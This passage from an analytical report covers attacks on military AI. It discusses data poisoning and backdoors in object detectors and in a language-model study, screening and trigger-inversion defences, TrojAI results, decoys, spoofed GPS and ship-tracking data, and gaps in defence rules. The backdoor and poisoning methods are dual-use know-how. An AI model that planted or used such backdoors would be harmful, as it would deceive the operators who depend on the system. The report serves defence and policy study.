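Souly and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, although ExecutiveGov describes the result as applying to a language model "of any size". They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

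The figure of 250 can't be applied to object detectors, because a model learns different amounts from a document and an image. A language model learns by predicting each successive piece of text, and the average poisoned document had 1,680 pieces. A poisoned image may contain only one marked object, but a detector usually processes each image many times during training (30 times in the TNO experiments). A painted trigger also changes in appearance with distance, angle and light, unlike a written one, which is identical every time. Producing gibberish is also simpler than ignoring one vehicle while still finding the others, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

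The principle behind the figure might still apply. When Chan and colleagues hid sheep instead of people, they poisoned only 1 percent of the images, or roughly 165, and the attack succeeded 37 percent of the time. The detector studies usually vary the share of poisoned images in a dataset of fixed size, so the number changes too. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned images constant while adding clean ones. If the number turned out to matter more than the share, 30 percent would greatly overstate the work needed to poison a large dataset.

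### Records, screening and retraining

The cheapest defence is a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and what the file contained. The record can include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Comparing hashes would reveal that an attacker had bought an expired domain and swapped the images hosted there. It would not reveal poison already present when the first hash was recorded, or false labels from an authorised contractor. Having two people independently label a random sample would help catch false labels. If 30 percent of the images have wrong labels, a random sample of 20 will include at least one 99.9 percent of the time.

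Liezenga and colleagues' own screening method, AutoDetect, looks for the trigger itself. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it on ordinary COCO photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unusual patches badly. AutoDetect slides a small window across the image, averages the rebuilding error within the window at each position, and takes the highest average as the image's score. It flags the image if that score is unusually high compared with errors on a sample of clean images. For MilCivVeh, this sample contained only 99 images, few enough for people to check by hand.

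The team compared detection methods by AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 for guessing).

| Images | AutoDetect | TRACE | PAD | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | not tested | 0.902 | 0.538 |
| COCO | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| VOC2007 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.725 | 0.555 |

PAD was built to find adversarial patches and PaDiM to find faults in factory products. The figures for TRACE come from its developers' own tests, so the comparison with AutoDetect is approximate.

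The table overstates AutoDetect's performance because both the patches and the window were 25 pixels wide. On COCO, AutoDetect's score with that window fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide, which is little better than guessing. Yet the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of any size against YOLOv10 when the team poisoned 30 percent of the images. Smaller windows raised the score, but the best result for 10-pixel patches was only 0.632. The team didn't retrain a detector after removing the flagged images, so it is unclear how much protection the screening gives.

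Screening software could save a lot of work even if it makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are poisoned, and the software catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the clean ones. People would then have to check 585 images instead of 10,000, but ten poisoned images would go undetected. Whether ten are enough to plant a backdoor is unclear, because it is not known whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset.

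Retraining from scratch on trusted data would remove poison that came from outside, but few armed forces have enough labelled images to do without public datasets and pretrained models. Fine-tuning a suspect model on a few clean images is easier but less effective. Dunnett and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 images, and in most cases *BadDet+* still hid more than 40 percent of marked objects. Those samples were very small, so fine-tuning on thousands of clean images might still work.

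A further option is to check images while the detector is in use. Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, which blends each detected object with pieces of 100 clean ones. An ordinary object's label should become less certain, while a trigger tends to force the same answer every time. At its most lenient setting, the method missed about 13 to 18 percent of poisoned images for three of the four attacks. (The published error rates are half as large, but they add up to 100 percent with the accuracy, so they appear to be shares of all the images, clean ones included.)

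### Finding backdoors in finished models

A buyer who receives only a finished model can't screen its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to address this problem. Work began in 2020. Teams competed in a series of rounds to build software that could tell clean models from backdoored ones, and at least two rounds used object detectors. NIST ran the software on models the teams had never seen.

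The teams settled on two main approaches. One, weight analysis, uses software to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model on any images. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a simple version, logistic regression, to models that include object detectors. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has similar clean and poisoned models for comparison. It is much less effective on large models. An army that has bought a single unusual detector may have no similar models to compare it with.

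Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to the trigger. The software searches for a pattern t that makes the following sum as small as possible:

average of L(f(x + t), target) + λ · size(t)

Here f(x + t) is the model's output when pattern t is added to image x, L is the loss for the label the attacker might want, and λ sets the penalty for large patterns. If a very small pattern makes the model label nearly every tank as a car, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially for larger models, but it needs far more computation. A detector with 40 vehicle types has 1,560 pairs of true and false labels to search. ODSCAN, a version designed for detectors, narrows the search, but *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that it fails when an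 attack isn't tied to a particular pair of classes.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. However, many detectors were tuned too closely to one round, and changes in the models' training settings could disrupt them. Much of the programme also dealt with fairly simple triggers, so its results are less informative about attackers who design backdoors to evade these detectors.

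Clean models caused false alarms too, because some had learned shortcuts that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. The radar networks that recognised vehicles from the ground around them had a similar flaw. The difference between a learned shortcut and a planted backdoor may not matter much to a military buyer, since an enemy can exploit either.

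The researchers also scanned models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is some reassurance about common backdoors, but a state that had poisoned one military supplier would have no reason to put the same model in a public repository.

Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. The teams made attacks less successful by retraining models or cutting out suspicious parts, but they could not guarantee that a repaired model was clean. Discarding a compromised model is safer, but the programme turned to repair in its later years because replacing a large model is often too expensive.

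## Decoys and false data in current conflicts

The patches, backdoors and false signals in the previous sections come mostly from experiments. Reports from wars usually describe attempts to fool a machine but not how the machine responded. Very few contain a measured effect on an AI system. More often, an official infers the effect from photographs or a commentator suggests it.

| Case | What is on record | Evidence of an effect on AI |
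|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Satellite photographs since 2023 | A US official's inference |
| US Marines against a person detector | A trial in the United States | All eight Marines undetected, according to an official |
| Russian decoy drones | Large numbers flown since 2024 | None published |
| Ground decoys aimed at classifiers | An essay by a decoy maker | A proposal |
| False tracks of two NATO warships | Ship-tracking data and webcam video from 2021 | None published |
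| Chinese vessel in the Middle East | Anonymous officials in 2026 | The AI erred, with no reported deception |

### Tyres on bombers

A satellite photograph from August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. The War Zone, a military news site, suggested at the time that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature or confuse cruise missiles that find their target by matching images, but added that nobody knew how well this worked. DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, later reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an air base inside the Arctic Circle.

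Most later coverage draws on an official statement by Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command. According to Xataka On, she made it at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the fuller quotation in SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*, Moore described a "classic unclassified example", a picture of a plane from above, and said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

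The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) said only that the tactic "likely aims" to confuse such weapons, which is closer to what Moore said. She named no model, missile or error rate in the quoted remarks, and Russia has never explained the tyres. She may have known of classified tests, but her remark alone can't show that the tyres ever protected a bomber.

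An image-matching seeker doesn't necessarily use machine learning, either. In a simple design, the missile compares its camera's view with a stored picture of the target and calculates a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Suppose that a bright aircraft fills half of the stored picture, the ground is dark, and tyres as dark as the ground cover a share q of the aircraft. The correlation between the two pictures is then:

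r = √((1 − q) / (1 + q))

A tyre 65 centimetres across covers about a third of a square metre, so 20 tyres cover between 6 and 7 square metres of a wing of roughly 150 square metres. That makes q about 0.04 and leaves the correlation at 0.96. Covering half of the aircraft would lower it to 0.58. Twenty tyres per wing should therefore hardly disturb a seeker of this kind. They might have more effect on a neural network, which can depend heavily on edges and texture, or on a seeker that compares outlines.

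Researchers could settle this inexpensively by running several detectors on aerial pictures of the same aircraft with tyres on it, with nothing on it, and with something else covering the same area. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service used small drones to attack several bomber bases, including Olenya. Its footage shows drones reaching aircraft despite the tyres on their wings. But pilots steered those drones by video link, reportedly with some help from AI, so the footage is weak evidence of whether tyres protect against missiles that must recognise a bomber on their own.

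### Marines in a cardboard box

The best-known case of people evading a detector in the field comes from a trial with friendly forces. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, citing Phil Root, then a senior official at DARPA. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they put the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected.

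All eight Marines evaded detection because the system had learned what a walking Marine looked like, and none of them matched it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another covered himself with branches and walked like a fir tree.

This is stronger evidence than Moore's remark because somebody watched the detector fail. The Marines worked partly in pairs and could copy one another, so their eight attempts weren't independent. If they had been, eight successes would put the true success rate above 69 percent with 95 percent confidence. The trial also tested only a handful of disguises, and Scharre gives Root's recollection rather than a data set. The account leaves out the most useful comparison, how often the system found a Marine who simply walked up on the seventh day.

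The Marines fooled the system without using gradients or the model's weights. But they had watched its training for six days and knew what it was trained to detect, an advantage an enemy would seldom have. Their disguises were also much cruder than an optimised patch. A sentry would have noticed a moving box, and software that flagged any object crossing open ground, however it was classified, might have done so too. Engineers could add boxes and somersaults to the training data within days, but another group of Marines would presumably find other ways to evade detection.

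### Decoys and paint in Ukraine

Reports of painted patterns contain even less detail. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* mentions that Russia also painted aircraft as a countermeasure, but describes neither the pattern nor any test. This may be a garbled reference to the aircraft outlines that Russia has painted on the ground at its bases. Those outlines are traditional decoys, meant to fool anyone looking at satellite images.

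Decoy drones have had a much clearer effect on the war. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Russian attacks since 2024 have included unarmed foam Gerbera drones and wooden Parodiya drones. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves and sends them back towards the radar. The lens makes a small drone's echo similar enough to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat the drone as a threat. According to media reports, decoys have made up half of some attacks.

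The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the attacker did. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone can shift the cost advantage to the defender, since it costs about $2,500, a quarter of the price of a $10,000 decoy.

The lens changes the physical echo, which can mislead a radar operator as easily as a neural network, so none of this requires a machine-learning model to make a mistake. To find an effect on AI, researchers would need to know how a classifier labelled armed and unarmed drones, and neither side publishes that information.

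The same essay proposes decoys designed to mislead the whole chain of sensors, fusion software and classifiers. Its author fought at Pokrovsk and then founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. In January 2025 he made a false radio call that sent Russian soldiers to check a trench, and he watched them through a drone's thermal camera. That call deceived people, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result".

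His proposal depends on an imitation signature being new to the enemy's model. He expects it to stay new only briefly, until the enemy retrains on confirmed decoys and can label them correctly. Even a rejected decoy would use up some of the enemy's analyst time or computing capacity. He calls both outcomes hypotheses because outsiders can't observe the classifiers' decisions.

Cost is a problem for decoys on the ground. An inflatable armoured vehicle costs between $10,000 and $100,000, which makes sense if it attracts a Javelin missile priced at about $217,000, but much less sense if the enemy investigates it with a $400 drone. A decoy meant only to use up such drones would have to cost a fraction of $400, and the essay reports no documented use of a radio emitter that cheap. A more expensive decoy could still be worthwhile if it drew attention away from a real advance.

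Ukraine's Third Army Corps credits deception with part of its success in Operation Vivaldi, a September 2026 offensive that retook the settlement of Nove. A special unit created false signatures to mislead Russian forces about the battlefield. But the corps also struck drone teams, jammed Russian drones and kept the operation secret, so the result can't be attributed to the false signatures, let alone to their effect on software.

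### How false data reaches a decision-support system

An enemy can sometimes bypass the sensors and corrupt the information that later stages of the system receive. Decision-support systems, which combine data and offer assessments or options to a human decision-maker, are especially exposed because they draw on so many sources. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that mixing military data with commercial and public data makes the system more useful but also lets in data that the military doesn't control. The two dangers are poisoned training sets and false data that the system receives while it is in use.

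Chinese companies already advertise AI analyses of this kind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that MizarVision has data including satellite images, aircraft broadcasts and ship-tracking messages, and that it claims to have located US weapons in the Middle East and revealed how carrier groups refuel. According to the Daily Herald, another firm, Jing'an, claims to have followed more than 100 US warships by cross-checking ship and flight data. US officials doubt that such firms can track stealth aircraft. The companies' claims come from marketing material, but they show which public feeds the companies say they put into AI tools.

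An attacker can feed false data to a military AI system by imitating the signals of navigation satellites. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so timing errors of about a microsecond can move the calculated position by hundreds of metres. A drone with a false position may photograph a real truck and label it correctly, but assign it the wrong coordinates. Fusion software could then record one truck as two, or match it to a different vehicle, and testing the image model would not reveal the problem.

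Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to avoid collisions. The standard messages carry no proof of who sent them. A false position can enter AIS data when somebody feeds false signals to a ship's GPS receiver, uses a transmitter to imitate a ship, or sends invented messages to a website that collects AIS data.

There are well-documented cases of false GPS positions and false ship-tracking (AIS) data. In June 2017, GPS receivers on at least 20 ships in the Black Sea placed them at an airport on land. In June 2021, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that AIS data showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odesa almost to the entrance of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. The reports of these incidents did not describe an effect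 on a military AI system.

Software can catch the cruder false positions by dividing the distance between two reported positions by the time between them. A ship that appears to move 50 kilometres in ten minutes would have to travel at 300 kilometres an hour. This check catches a sudden jump to an airport, but not a false track that moves at a normal speed. The webcams exposed the warships' false tracks because they provided independent evidence. If three websites republish the same AIS message, a system that counts them as three confirmations will place too much confidence in a false position.

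Synthetic images can reach military AI through public reporting. During the war with Iran, a widely shared video appeared to show the US carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire. AFP found that the video was AI-generated and matched an Instagram post from August 2025, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*. US Central Command knew where the carrier was and rejected Iran's claim to have hit it. A third country's system that relied on public video would have had more difficulty identifying the fake, though there is no report that any was deceived.

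Tests of civilian chatbots suggest how such material could spread into AI-written assessments. NewsGuard (2025) put false claims to 11 chatbots in June 2025, and 94 of the 330 answers (28 percent) contained false information. The most widely repeated claim was that flight data showed a Chinese military aircraft entering Iran. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in five months but gave no error rate. In one case, most of the chatbots it asked said an AI-generated picture was real. Military systems, which neither test examined, may have better sources and safeguards.

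### The Chinese vessel

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an AI-supported intelligence report stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported this in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Dozens of outlets repeated the story, but their accounts rely on CNN's anonymous sources and don't independently corroborate it.

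Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials discovered the error when they re-examined the report shortly before a planned operation.

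According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false". The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

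Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone deceived the system. They describe a chatbot that drew the wrong conclusion, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* treats the case as a hallucination, the usual term for a confident false statement from a language model. A forged manifest would have been a different failure, because the chatbot could have read it correctly and still been wrong. Outsiders can't rule out a forgery without seeing the manifest or the chatbot's records.

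Homeland Security News Wire nevertheless uses the incident to illustrate the risks of combining data sources. It also writes that the components were supposedly bound for Iran, but AFP's summary of the CNN story, published in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), does not mention that destination. The case does support the narrower point that once software has merged several sources into one statement, a reader can no longer tell which source an error came from, or whether any source supports the statement.

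The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because readers are more likely to doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen than a report in the standard format, which looks like checked intelligence. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is unknown what checks the report went through or whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had introduced an error. The potential scale is large, since more than 1.3 million people in the US defence department had used its GenAI.mil service within five months. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, one source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, which have no single set of rules for using AI.

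### Why few public cases prove little

There seems to be no public case in which investigators established that an enemy had deceived a military AI system in combat. This suggests that such attacks are rare only if they would be likely to become public, which requires somebody to keep enough data to notice the error, recognise it as deception, and disclose it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that these steps have probabilities of 50, 20 and 20 percent. Their product is 2 percent, so the chance that n independent attacks all stay out of public view is

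0.98ⁿ

On these assumptions, the chance that no case would become public is 82 percent if there were ten successful attacks and below 2 percent if there were 200. The lack of public cases is therefore reasonable evidence against hundreds of successful attacks, but almost no evidence against a handful.

Disclosure is unlikely because both sides have reasons to keep quiet. A force whose detector has failed doesn't want to reveal the weakness, and an attacker who announces a success gives the enemy a reason to retrain its detector. However, officials and decoy makers may want credit for a deception, so the claims that do appear probably overstate how well deception works. The case of the Chinese vessel became public only because people spoke anonymously months later, and no enemy had to keep it secret.

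Poor records are a more basic obstacle. To reconstruct an error, investigators need the raw sensor data, the exact version of the model, its outputs and confidence scores, and the operator's response. A missile that hits the wrong aircraft destroys its own camera and computer. A drone may send its operator compressed video but not its detector's confidence scores. Without those records, investigators may not be able to tell from the crater whether a tyre changed the model's label for the target or a gust moved the missile.

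Even complete records can be ambiguous, because deception often exploits mistakes that a system also makes on its own. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an investigation into a missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 that killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators blamed a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information. No deception was reported, but an intruder could have caused the same strike by removing the note. Confusing accidental failures and attacks can also affect how a state responds.

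Investigators could distinguish between some of these explanations by replaying the saved input through the same model with and without the suspicious object or message. If the error disappears when the item is removed, that item probably caused it. They would still need other evidence, such as a captured order or the same pattern at several sites, to show that somebody put it there on purpose.

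## Defence rules and test requirements in the United States, Britain, NATO and the EU

Developers are more likely to test a model against attacks, and to save the inputs that investigators would need to replay, if a rule requires it. US and British defence rules now require protection against adversarial attacks, and the US rule is older than the equivalent civilian law in the EU. But none of the public texts seems to set a minimum score for a system under attack. The written rules therefore only partly support the argument Saltini (2024) made in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, that defences against attacks on military AI were lagging behind.

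### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The armed services must design any AI in these weapons to cope with real-world conditions and withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing", which includes evasion attacks. The directive doesn't name data poisoning, but its list of possible causes of failure includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, which would cover a supplier who delivers a model with a backdoor.

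Before a weapon enters service, tests have to show that it works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This leaves testers a lot of discretion, and someone who had read about RAND's Jeep trial could reasonably exclude printed patches as impracticable. Testers must also verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If those requirements don't mention patches or altered radar echoes, a detector can pass without being tested against either.

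The directive comes closest to setting a pass mark where it makes the Pentagon's head of research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities, which include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. It gives no thresholds itself. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but gives no number for those levels either.

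The US military services test their own weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the services, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the test conditions, including the enemy's possible actions, were realistic. New autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A substantial change in expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

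The directive's biggest gap is that it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It would not normally cover software that searches aerial images for a hidden truck, a network that identifies radio transmitters, or the chatbot in the case of the Chinese vessel. Errors in such software can still lead to an attack. If an image-analysis tool reports a false target and an officer passes it on, the weapon may hit exactly what its operator selected, and none of the tests the directive requires would have caught the error.

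### Changes in Washington since 2025

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. According to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, the memorandum also tells agencies to ensure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules on weapons.

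Congress has been more specific about poisoning. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 ordered a study of vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military applications and a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in the defence department's foundation models. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders a security framework for AI that the department buys. The framework must address risks including data poisoning and adversarial tampering. The act also calls for a common way of assessing AI models by June 2027, which could eventually produce a pass mark.

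The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a statement of policy, so it creates duties only where an order, law or contract follows. ExecutiveGov overstates its legal force by writing that it "mandates" secure and robust AI for national security.

One binding Pentagon instruction, which covers AI-assisted software development, took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams writing proprietary software may use only AI tools that meet the security requirements in the department's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. Records like these would help investigators trace poisoned data, but the instruction does not cover AI that interprets sensor data.

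In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the independent test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. A Senate draft of the 2027 authorisation act would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The services already have their own test agencies, so the proposal wouldn't necessarily remove the independent check, but it would give a smaller office one more organisation to oversee.

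### Britain's JSP 936

British rules cover more systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to every defence project that includes AI, including unarmed drones and image-analysis software as well as weapons. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Project teams must analyse AI-specific security risks, such as data poisoning. They must also consider how an enemy could use a misleading input to cause a wrong output (an evasion attack). They must document the source of training and test data, including third-party data, partly to make sure that nobody has planted vulnerabilities.

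The duty to test against these attacks is less direct. JSP 936 relies on an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a team has shown that its AI works acceptably. Teams must show that the AI behaves safely outside that domain, and must consider departures from it that they can reasonably expect, including those an enemy causes. But a truck with a printed patch on its roof, photographed at noon from 50 metres, may meet every condition the team wrote down, so the team could decide that its ordinary tests were enough.

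JSP 936 doesn't seem to set a numerical pass mark. The ministry says that prescribing a single solution for such different technologies is neither possible nor appropriate, though it forbids the use of AI where the remaining uncertainty is too great. It also suggests that a team replacing a person or an older system with AI may argue that the risk is no greater than before. This standard would be demanding if teams applied it under attack. A human analyst would still recognise a truck with a colourful pattern on its roof, so a detector that missed the truck would be worse than the analyst it replaced. JSP 936 doesn't require teams to make this comparison.

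A separate team has to verify each machine-learning model, preferably with data the team collected itself. This check would probably expose mass mislabelling like that in TNO's experiment on military vehicles, but not a well-designed backdoor.

The ministry's cover note weakens all these duties. It describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet the requirements should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry promises a review at least every two years, so the next is due by November 2026.

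### NATO and the EU

NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, is a political commitment, and each ally still buys and tests its own equipment. The public summary of the 2021 version warned that opponents would try to interfere with allied AI and called for security audits to "stress-test" such systems, but it did not set a test method or a threshold. According to JSP 936, a NATO review board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. That standard could have more effect than the strategy if allies wrote it into their contracts.

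The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the clearest legal text on these attacks, but Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs or performance. It names data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples as attacks that developers must take measures against where appropriate. A dual-use product, such as a drone detector sold to both an army and an airport, may still have to comply for the airport, so the army might benefit from protections that the law didn't require for it.

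The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk civilian systems, to 2 December 2027 for those in listed areas such as critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 15 will require only an "appropriate" level of robustness, which technical standards will have to define. A defence ministry could use the Act's list of attacks in its own rules, but the Act sets no pass mark for it to adopt.

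EU defence bodies offer advice that member states do not have to follow. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* includes a risk analysis that describes adversarial attacks. A separate annex from the agency lists frameworks and software for checking AI, including a ten-step process for assessing whether a system is trustworthy.

The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Names evasion | Names poisoning | Requires adversarial testing | Sets a pass mark | Assigns a tester | Binds |
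|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, as "adversarial attacks" | No | Yes, in general terms | No | The services, with an independent office for major programmes | US defence department, for weapons |
| US defence act for 2026 | As tampering | Yes | Orders a framework | No | No | US defence department, and suppliers through contracts |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, as misleading input | Yes | Requires analysis, and testing indirectly | None found | A separate verification team | UK defence ministry, and suppliers through contracts |
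| NATO AI strategy (2021, revised 2024) | As interference | Not separately | Encourages it | No | No | Nobody legally |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes | Yes | Requires protective measures | No | The developer, or sometimes an outside body | Developers of civilian high-risk AI, from December 2027 |

### Voluntary catalogues of attacks

Existing catalogues of attacks are a starting point for turning these general duties into tests. The 2025 NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. It also describes defences and their limits. MITRE ATLAS, a public database run by the US non-profit MITRE, is more like a handbook for AI red teams. It breaks attacks into steps, from gathering information about a model to causing harm with it, and illustrates them with real incidents and exercises.

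Neither has legal force. A test plan could make them binding by requiring a team to consider every relevant technique in ATLAS and explain any it left out. That would be a better requirement than "robust AI", because an outside reviewer could check whether the team had met it. But a complete checklist wouldn't show how well the system resisted any attack.

National cybersecurity agencies have published similar guides. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre divides attacks on machine learning into seven classes, including the poisoning of training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that attackers can poison a model during fine-tuning or by giving false feedback to a model that learns from its users. False feedback could also poison military detectors that developers retrain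 on operators' corrections.

### How long the rules took

One way to measure how far defence rules lag behind research is to compare the year researchers published an attack with the year a binding defence text named or clearly described it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND date attacks that slightly alter every pixel to 2013 and adversarial patches to 2017. Researchers described a practical poisoning attack on a common type of classifier in 2012 and backdoors in neural networks in 2017.

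| Attack | Published | US defence text | British defence text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of neural networks | 2013 | 2023 (10 years) | 2024 (11 years) |
| Adversarial patches | 2017 | 2023 (6 years) | 2024 (7 years) |
| Data poisoning | 2012 | 2025 (13 years) | 2024 (12 years) |
| Backdoors in neural networks | 2017 | 2025 (8 years) | 2024 (7 years) |

The dates for patches and backdoors assume that general terms such as "adversarial attacks" and "data poisoning" cover them. Other manuals, some unpublished, may have named an attack earlier, so the true gaps could be shorter.

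Counting from publication also makes rule-makers look slower than they were. In 2013, armed forces had hardly any neural networks to protect, so they had little use for a rule on them. The Pentagon began Project Maven, its best-known effort to analyse drone video with AI, in 2017. The US named adversarial attacks in its rules six years after that, and poisoning eight years after.

The EU's civilian law is a fairer comparison for defence rules than the research literature. It named evasion and poisoning in 2024, a year after the US directive covered evasion and a few months before JSP 936 covered both. Its duties will not apply until more than three years after JSP 936 appeared. On this evidence, defence rules lag behind the attacks but not behind civilian rules.

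The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required rigorous testing of autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists quoted its list of possible causes of failure, which included cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "other enemy countermeasures or actions". The 2023 version keeps that list almost word for word. Read broadly, the list covered adversarial examples a year before anyone had computed an effective one for a neural network, so the rules arguably did not lag behind the research. But the new clause on adversarial attacks gives testers a specific reason to try printed adversarial patches, which the general wording does not.

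### Why there is still no pass mark

Officials can't easily decide how much resistance to demand without field results showing how often attacks work. DARPA started its SABER exercises because the risk to battlefield AI was largely unknown, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of an enemy deceiving such a system in combat. But the lack of field results doesn't explain why the attacks took so long to appear in rules, since EU legislators named evasion and poisoning without better field evidence than defence ministries had.

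A pass mark also requires an agreed measure of robustness, which doesn't exist. The experiments on aerial patches reported mean average precision, recall, objectness scores and success rates, and used patches of different sizes at different heights. A rule that demanded 90 percent accuracy under attack would be meaningless unless it specified the measure, patch size and height. Saltini recommended that states develop metrics for how cyber vulnerabilities would affect each area in which they use AI, but she did not propose one.

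Even with an agreed measure, proof would take many trials. Suppose a rule required 95 percent confidence that an attack succeeds less than a share p of the time. If the trials are independent and the attack fails in all of them, testers need at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

trials. For p = 5 percent, n is 59. For p = 1 percent, it is 299. Testers can run that many images through a detector in a few seconds, but 299 drone flights against one patch design would be expensive, and the result would apply only to that design. An enemy who learned of the test could design another. A realistic rule would probably combine thousands of digital trials with a few flights to check that the digital results carried over.

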